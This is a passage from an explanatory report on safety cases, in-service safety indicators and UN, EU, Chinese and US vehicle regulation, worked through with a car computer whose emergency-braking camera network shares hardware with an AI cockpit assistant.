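Critics doubt that safety cases make anything safer. In an official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers", as Hawkins recounts. Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. They may also write the case after the design is finished, when changing it has become expensive.

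The Nimrod review also supports the opposing view that the fault lies in how companies write safety cases. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

A central computer supports arguments on both sides. The carmaker usually chooses the chip years before it has measurements with the final network and assistant. If those measurements are poor, the carmaker will be tempted to redefine the acceptable delay. Writing the joining claims before choosing the chip would at least show which measurements the carmaker needs and what results would count as failure.

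Even careful authors make mistakes that favour their own system. SMIRK's written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-picture sequences. Borg and colleagues report this requirement as met, but they compare the measured rate with a limit of 3%. The network alone has a rate of 0.13%, which meets both limits. With the anomaly detector, the rate is 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. This may be a copying error, but an assessor who compared the two limits would have found it.

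Outsiders can find such a mismatch because Borg and colleagues published their safety case. Carmakers rarely have a reason to publish theirs. SMIRK's industry partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for software that runs only in a simulator.

### Searching for defeaters

To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins makes the search for objections part of writing the case. After writing each level of the argument, the developers list the serious challenges to it before adding the next. They can answer a challenge with evidence that it is wrong, or change the system or the argument. They can also add a confidence argument or an operational argument, or arrange to monitor the problem in use.

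Hawkins demonstrates this with an insulin pump whose listed hazards are low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The search turns up reports of allergic reactions to the pump's materials, so the developers add a fourth hazard to the list and a fourth branch to the argument. An argument based only on the original list could have been complete and convincing without covering allergic reactions.

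In the running example, a useful challenge to the platform claim would be that the delay tests never directed all memory traffic at a single bank. The carmaker can run that test, or limit the claim to accidental faults and cover deliberate attacks elsewhere. For the runtime checks, the developers could list every input the checker shares with the camera network and corrupt each one in a test. Hawkins recommends keeping a record of the answered challenges so later readers can see why the developers rejected them. After an update, the developers can also use this record to find answers that may no longer hold.

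It is unknown how much bias this removes, because the pump is a simplified illustration and Hawkins leaves validation on larger systems to future work. Developers who search their own argument for objections may overlook those that would delay the launch, so they are not the best people to decide when the search is complete.

### Independent assessment

An outside reader can bring in failures from other projects and notice assumptions the developers no longer see. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the same company. That assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The detailed technical judgement comes from a self-assessment that uses experts from the development team.

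An audit of this kind would probably catch SMIRK's mismatched limits. It might not catch a missing claim about late pictures, because evidence would support each existing claim. For a shared computer, the assessor should therefore understand both neural networks and processor timing, or the carmaker should appoint two people who have to agree on the interaction branch. The assessor should also be able to choose tests and run them on the vehicle's own chip, because the carmaker's test reports cover only the tests the carmaker thought of.

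### Can anyone measure confidence?

A manager who has to approve the car will want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. One approach assigns a probability to each supporting claim and combines them. If the argument depends on 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, warns of this effect in large arguments. The result also depends heavily on the confidence assigned to each claim. At 99.9% per claim, the total rises to 98%, but no engineer can reliably tell 99% from 99.9% when judging whether a list of hazards is complete. The claims are also not independent, since one mistake in the description of the computer could make several of them false.

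Graydon and Holloway examined such methods and reached rather negative conclusions. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that these conclusions do not apply to Assurance 2.0, because it requires a logically sound argument first and numbers only afterwards. They have an interest in that answer, since the method is theirs. But they don't rely on numbers alone, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats their view that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

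Another approach counts defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score such as 18|20, which means the developers have resolved 18 of 20 defeaters. The score shows progress, but it gives every defeater the same weight, so a missing signature counts as much as an untested path into the driving partition's memory. A team could also raise its score to 98|100 by adding 80 trivial defeaters and resolving them all.

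The critics are probably right that nobody can give a trustworthy probability for the whole argument, but engineers can measure parts of it. They can estimate upper bounds for the rate of missed pedestrians, the longest delay and the rate of hardware failures, and a safety case can state each bound with its statistical confidence. For the remaining doubts, the person who approves the car needs a list of the unresolved defeaters and the worst result if each turns out to be true. This list fits Assurance 2.0, which requires somebody to accept each unresolved defeater explicitly before the case is complete.

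### Indicators in service

Some claims in the safety case can be measured only after the car is on sale. A safety performance indicator is a metric that tracks whether a claim still holds. It is most useful when it tracks an assumption, because an assumption can fail long before anyone is hurt.

Suppose the carmaker claims in the safety case that the platform will lose more than three of 14 consecutive pictures no more than once per 10,000 hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, should then report at most about 10 such events a day. If the cars report 40 in one day, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the carmaker knows that the claim is false. Accidents would take far longer to reveal the problem, because most of these gaps occur when nobody is in front of the car.

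The carmaker has to decide beforehand how a bad reading will affect the safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts qualitative and quantitative methods. In a qualitative method, a defeater either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, so the carmaker needs a threshold, such as 20 events a day. A quantitative method adjusts the confidence in the claim as data arrive. A threshold is easier to defend for a claim about delays, because the safety case already contains a delay limit. Gradual updates may suit weaker signals, such as a slow rise in how often drivers brake hard without a request from the camera network.

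The car can count late camera images but not the pedestrians it missed, so an indicator that shows no problems supports the claim about the platform much more strongly than the claim about the camera network. The claim about the camera network still depends mainly on tests done before the car is sold.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, Hawkins suggests restricting the system, or even stopping its use, while engineers assess the problem. On a central computer, the restriction can be narrow. If late pictures are the cause, the carmaker can leave emergency braking on and either lower the assistant's memory allowance or switch the assistant off while the car is moving.

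## What approval authorities require

A carmaker writes its own safety case, but in Europe, Japan and many other markets it cannot sell the car until an approval authority has accepted the evidence. The authority grants type approval, which covers every car of the same design. It grants separate approvals for each regulated function, such as emergency braking, and for some company processes, such as handling software updates. No approval covers the central computer as a whole. The computer in the running example therefore falls under several regulations, but the effect of one program on another may not clearly fall under any of them.

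### Rules by function

Most of these rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body. The table shows which of them apply to emergency braking and the functions that share its chip.

| Function | Main rule | What the carmaker has to show | Evidence about interference on shared hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking in cars | UN Regulation No. 152 | Track tests and a safety concept for the electronics | Indirect, through the safety concept |
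| Driver assistance that steers and controls speed | UN Regulation No. 171 | Audit, track and road tests, monitoring in service | Indirect, through the audit and a description of links to other vehicle systems |
| Automated driving | UN Regulation No. 185 or Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Audited safety management, safety case, credible tests, reports from service | Indirect, as one possible cause of unreasonable risk |
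| Cybersecurity | UN Regulation No. 155 | A management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle | Interactions between parts, as routes for an attack |
| Software updates | UN Regulation No. 156 | A management system and records for each update | Dependencies between the updated system and others |
| Cockpit assistant | No function approval of its own | Security and update processes only | Only through its effect on approved functions |

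Indirect duties are easy to overlook. In the earlier update example, a larger assistant made the camera network miss its deadline. If nobody speaks to the assistant during the track test, the car may still pass. Testers could reveal the problem by keeping the assistant busy throughout.

### The new rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task themselves. It adopted the same requirements in two votes because countries belong to two agreements. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, whereas the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, China and Canada, has no such mutual recognition.

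Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement and is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of "roughly one month", which does not fit this procedure.

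Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement. *ADS* (2026), published on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists 12 votes in favour and three abstentions. The World Forum entered the regulation in the agreement's registry on the day of the vote, but it binds carmakers only in countries that have put it into national law.

The requirements have four main parts. Auditors examine the carmaker's safety management system, which must cover the driving system's whole life. The carmaker must show in a safety case that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and the driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The carmaker must also show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible. After the sale, it must monitor the cars, report on their performance and record safety-relevant data.

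None of these parts is specifically about shared hardware, but a complete safety case would still have to cover it. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, points out that the rules set no single performance metric. An authority can therefore ask for delay measurements, but it has to decide to do so itself.

A carmaker's argument that its simulation tests are credible should cover timing. Developers often run simulations on data-centre GPUs, which do not reproduce delays on the vehicle's chip. Even if a carmaker proves that its simulated pedestrians look realistic, its results could still arrive earlier than they would in the vehicle.

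Reports from service have a similar limit. The European Commission tested two possible safety indicators on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. Indicators like these can reveal that a car drives too close, but the carmaker needs counts of late camera images to detect that a language model delayed the car's camera network.

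### Guidance and unfinished business

Authorities in different countries could read such broad requirements differently, so experts have written a guidance and interpretation document with explanations and examples. A version dated 13 November went to the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group planned to submit the document in November for adoption in March 2027, and that the guidance creates no new obligations. An authority can therefore use it to support a request for timing evidence, but not to make that evidence compulsory.

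In September, the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. A working group will propose amendments until January 2029. Its topics include software updates and end-to-end driving networks. Japan wants the group to identify the difficulties with such networks, such as the possibility that investigators cannot reproduce a decision after an accident, before it considers special requirements.

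Another UK paper, written with the country's approval authority, considers approving an automated driving system as a separate unit. A supplier could then have its system assessed once and sell it to several carmakers. The paper mentions that the requirements are hard to split, that companies may withhold information, and that legal responsibility is unclear. A central computer makes all three problems worse. The supplier cannot know which assistant a carmaker will install next to its driving software, so approving the unit separately could not show whether the two work together. The paper also proposes validation in the vehicle, which would be the natural point to measure delays.

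### Driver assistance and emergency braking

The running example is outside Regulation 185 because the driver remains responsible. If the car also offered assistance that steers and controls speed for long periods, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, would apply to that function.

Regulation 171 requires the system to check that the driver is paying attention, to warn a driver who is not, and to stop the car if the driver does not respond. Driver monitoring is therefore part of an approved function. If it shares the AI accelerator with the assistant, a delay on the accelerator could make the warning late.

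The regulation words its requirements in three ways, depending on how an authority can check them. "Shall" marks what the system must always do, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the system cannot succeed. "Shall be designed to" applies where an assessor learns more from the design than from a test. Freedom from interference would fit this third wording best, because no test can cover every combination of programs.

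The carmaker's application must include documents that explain the system's basic design and how it is linked to other vehicle systems. These documents should list not only messages but also shared memory, caches and accelerators as links.

UN Regulation No. 79 on steering addresses the problem a little more directly. Its annex on electronic systems requires the carmaker to state the priorities of signals that share a data path, wherever those priorities could affect safety. This requirement fits messages on a vehicle network better than memory traffic inside a chip, but an assessor could reasonably apply it to memory traffic too.

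For emergency braking, Regulation 152 relies heavily on track tests. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's emergency-braking group agreed in November 2026 to prioritize night tests with pedestrians. The group plans new requirements that would enter into force in September 2028, with transition periods until 2030 or 2031. Darkness will make the tests harder for the camera network but will not change the processing load on the chip.

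### Cybersecurity and software updates

Under Regulations 155 and 156, an authority first certifies the carmaker's management system, for at most three years at a time, and then approves the vehicle type.

Under Regulation 155, the carmaker has to assess the risks to the vehicle's parts and their interactions, protect the vehicle against those risks, and report on its monitoring at least once a year. If the car has a dedicated environment for other companies' apps, the carmaker also has to secure it. The cockpit partition in the running example may well be such an environment. Interference matters under this regulation when somebody causes it on purpose, so the risk assessment should include the attack on a single memory bank that Sullivan and colleagues tested.

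Regulation 156 comes closest to requiring evidence about interference. The carmaker must have a process to identify how an updated system depends on other systems. It must also record whether an update affects any approved system or other system that the car needs for safe operation. An update that installs a larger assistant and slows the camera network clearly affects such a system. But the regulation leaves the method to the carmaker, and a team could overlook this effect if its dependency list contains only software interfaces.

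Software identification numbers can also hide the connection. Each regulated function can have a number for the software relevant to its approval, which Regulation 171 defines as software that contributes to the approved characteristics of the vehicle. The assistant is unlikely to meet that definition, so the number would stay the same even if a new assistant doubled the memory traffic. A carmaker can fix this by treating the assistant's resource contract as part of the braking function's approved configuration.

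Carmakers and authorities also disagree about who should issue the certificates. A 2026 proposal would require one authority to issue both the management-system certificate and the vehicle approval. Industry associations objected in September that this could mean two or three approvals of the same management system. Their objection to the extra paperwork is plausible, but having one authority see both the update process and the vehicle would help for a shared computer.

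### When a change needs approval

If an update changes no approved characteristic, the carmaker records why this is so and needs no further approval. If the update changes an approved system, the carmaker must notify the authority, which can extend the existing approval with or without new tests. A change in the essential aspects of the design creates a new type and requires a new approval. Under Regulation 171, those aspects include vehicle features that significantly influence the performance of the assistance system. An assistant that delays this system could arguably be such a feature.

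The following outcomes are illustrative, since the authority decides each case.

| Change | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| The assistant learns a new language and stays within its resource contract | No new approval |
| A larger assistant delays the camera network | The carmaker limits the assistant, or has to involve the authority |
| The carmaker retrains the camera network | Extension, probably with new tests and a new software number |
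| Supervised assistance becomes automated driving | New approval under Regulation 185 |

The World Forum's 2024 paper on AI supports the third row. Updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). GlobalAutoRegs reports that another UN document treats a retrained network as a new version of the system, which needs new validation and assessment and a controlled update under Regulation 156. The same document rules out networks that continue to learn while customers drive.

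### The UN group on AI

The 2024 paper is guidance, and governments disagreed at the time about how much official weight to give it. The World Forum has since set up an informal group on AI, which circulated a draft reference document in May 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists six categories of risk from the draft. The last column of the table applies them to the running example.

| Category | Risks named in the draft | Possible case in the running example |
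|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Poor documentation and governance | Nobody recorded which assistant ran during the delay tests |
| Specification | Wrong definition of the intended use | The requirements omit unlit roads |
| Model and training | Black-box behaviour, lack of robustness | Engineers cannot explain a missed pedestrian |
| Data management | Poisoned data, data unlike the real input | The training pictures come from another country |
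| Verification and validation | Insufficient test coverage | All tests ran with the assistant switched off |
| Operation | Gradual change in traffic, undetected failures | The network overlooks a new kind of scooter |

None of the six categories is devoted to interference, though it could fit under test coverage or the whole system. The omission is understandable in a document about AI, since slow memory delays ordinary programs as well as neural networks. But a carmaker could work through all six categories without measuring any delays.

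There was disagreement from the start about how many risks to list. An April catalogue contained 23. GlobalAutoRegs reports that OICA and CLEPA, the associations of carmakers and of European suppliers, proposed a version with 14. The UK wanted to add six organisational risks, including a lack of independence between developers and testers, and poor control of AI supply chains. Both are familiar problems on a computer that runs software from many companies.

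In June, OICA and CLEPA asked the group to remove a separate entry on systematic differences in performance, such as a network missing wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians, and to rely on a neighbouring entry instead. Canada wanted to describe bias as such differences and to add the risk that retraining makes a network lose abilities it had before. France defended the entries on unreliable uncertainty estimates and on deliberately manipulated inputs. Germany and Japan went further and proposed recommended requirements for datasets, test criteria and thresholds.

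The American carmakers' association replied that the document should inform later decisions without pre-empting them. The US government marked passages that it considered outside the group's remit, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Industry has a good reason to keep the list of risks short, because an authority may turn it into a checklist. But the disputed entries describe real problems, such as a retrained network that misses fewer pedestrians overall but more children.

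GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group shortened the draft at its June meeting, limiting the uses of AI in the main text to driving functions and removing a section on other uses. It also reports that a reorganised August version restored driver assessment and vehicle monitoring in one annex and moved the detailed table of practices to another. The listed uses do not include cockpit assistants, although these assistants can affect all the listed functions.

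In October, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system", a certified company process for data, training, testing and updates. It would avoid special tests for AI products and repeated approval of model updates, so carmakers could deliver improvements faster. Its weakness is that an auditor would check whether the carmaker has a process for measuring delays and missed pedestrians, but might never see the results for a particular release. A sensible compromise would require the carmaker to send those results to the authority with each new network.

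The group's work is not binding. GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) notes that informal groups only develop proposals, and in June the group described its draft as unfinished. The group has until June 2027 to deliver a formal version, which would still be a reference document. Any requirement would need a later amendment to a regulation.

### The European Union

EU law makes several UN regulations compulsory, and the EU's AI Act adds little to them for driving functions. The Act groups vehicles with other products that have their own safety laws, so its duties for high-risk AI do not apply directly to a vehicle's safety components. But the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

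One of the duties, in Article 15, is relevant to a shared computer because it requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible against errors and faults in its environment, including those from interaction with other systems. If the Commission carried this duty into vehicle law, an authority would have a clearer basis for asking about interference. Until then, the AI Act does not require a carmaker to prove this resilience for the camera network.

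The cockpit assistant, by contrast, is not a safety component as long as it cannot command anything dangerous. Under the Act's ordinary transparency rule, its users must be able to tell that they are talking to an AI. Driver monitoring for fatigue does not count as emotion recognition, which the Act regulates more strictly.

According to a headline in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has entered into force. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly to postpone the duties for high-risk AI. Postponing them makes little difference to emergency braking, because they never applied to it directly.

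The EU has had its own approval rules for cars without a driver since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers vehicles in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The application form requires a list of control units, diagrams of the system and its interconnections, an outline of the software architecture, and an account of how the system handles faults. An assessor would see from these entries that the driving software shares a computer with other programs, but none specifically requires the carmaker to state how much those programs slow it down.

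### China

China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's industry ministry says the standard covers the core of the UN global regulation and adds more detailed requirements, user training and standard test scenarios (刘, 2026, *联合国自动驾驶全球技术法规正式获批发布 我国牵头制定并同步推进强制性国标*).

The standard's rules on failures affect the choice of hardware. If the driver of a level 3 car does not take over when prompted, the car must be able to change lanes and try to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The car must therefore be fail-operational, so the standard is stricter about losing the computer than about the computer running slowly.

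The standard covers levels 3 and 4, so it excludes most Chinese cars with driver assistance. By the ministry's figures, 69% of new passenger cars in early 2026 had level 2 assistance. Separate mandatory standards on cybersecurity (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496) have applied to new types since January 2026. They cover processes and protections similar to those in the UN regulations, so an assistant update in a level 2 car raises much the same question about its effect on other functions.

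### The United States

The US has no type approval. Carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can test cars on sale and demand recalls. A 2024 rule on emergency braking set a deadline of September 2029 for most new light vehicles and includes pedestrian tests in darkness. As with the UN rule, a carmaker can pass such performance tests without showing how its programs share a chip.

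The US voted for the global regulation on automated driving, but the vote does not make it US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. Comments are open until July 2027, and the planned chapters include safety cases, safety management and testing. The chapter on safety cases would be an obvious place to address shared hardware, but carmakers could ignore the guidance without breaking any rule.

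NHTSA requires incident reports for automated driving and level 2 assistance, and has proposed continuing the requirement with shorter forms that focus on safety-critical information. Such a report can show that a car failed to brake, but an investigator would need the computer's records to tell whether the camera network was late. A carmaker that never measured its delays would have to reconstruct them during a recall investigation, possibly using a version of the assistant it had already replaced.
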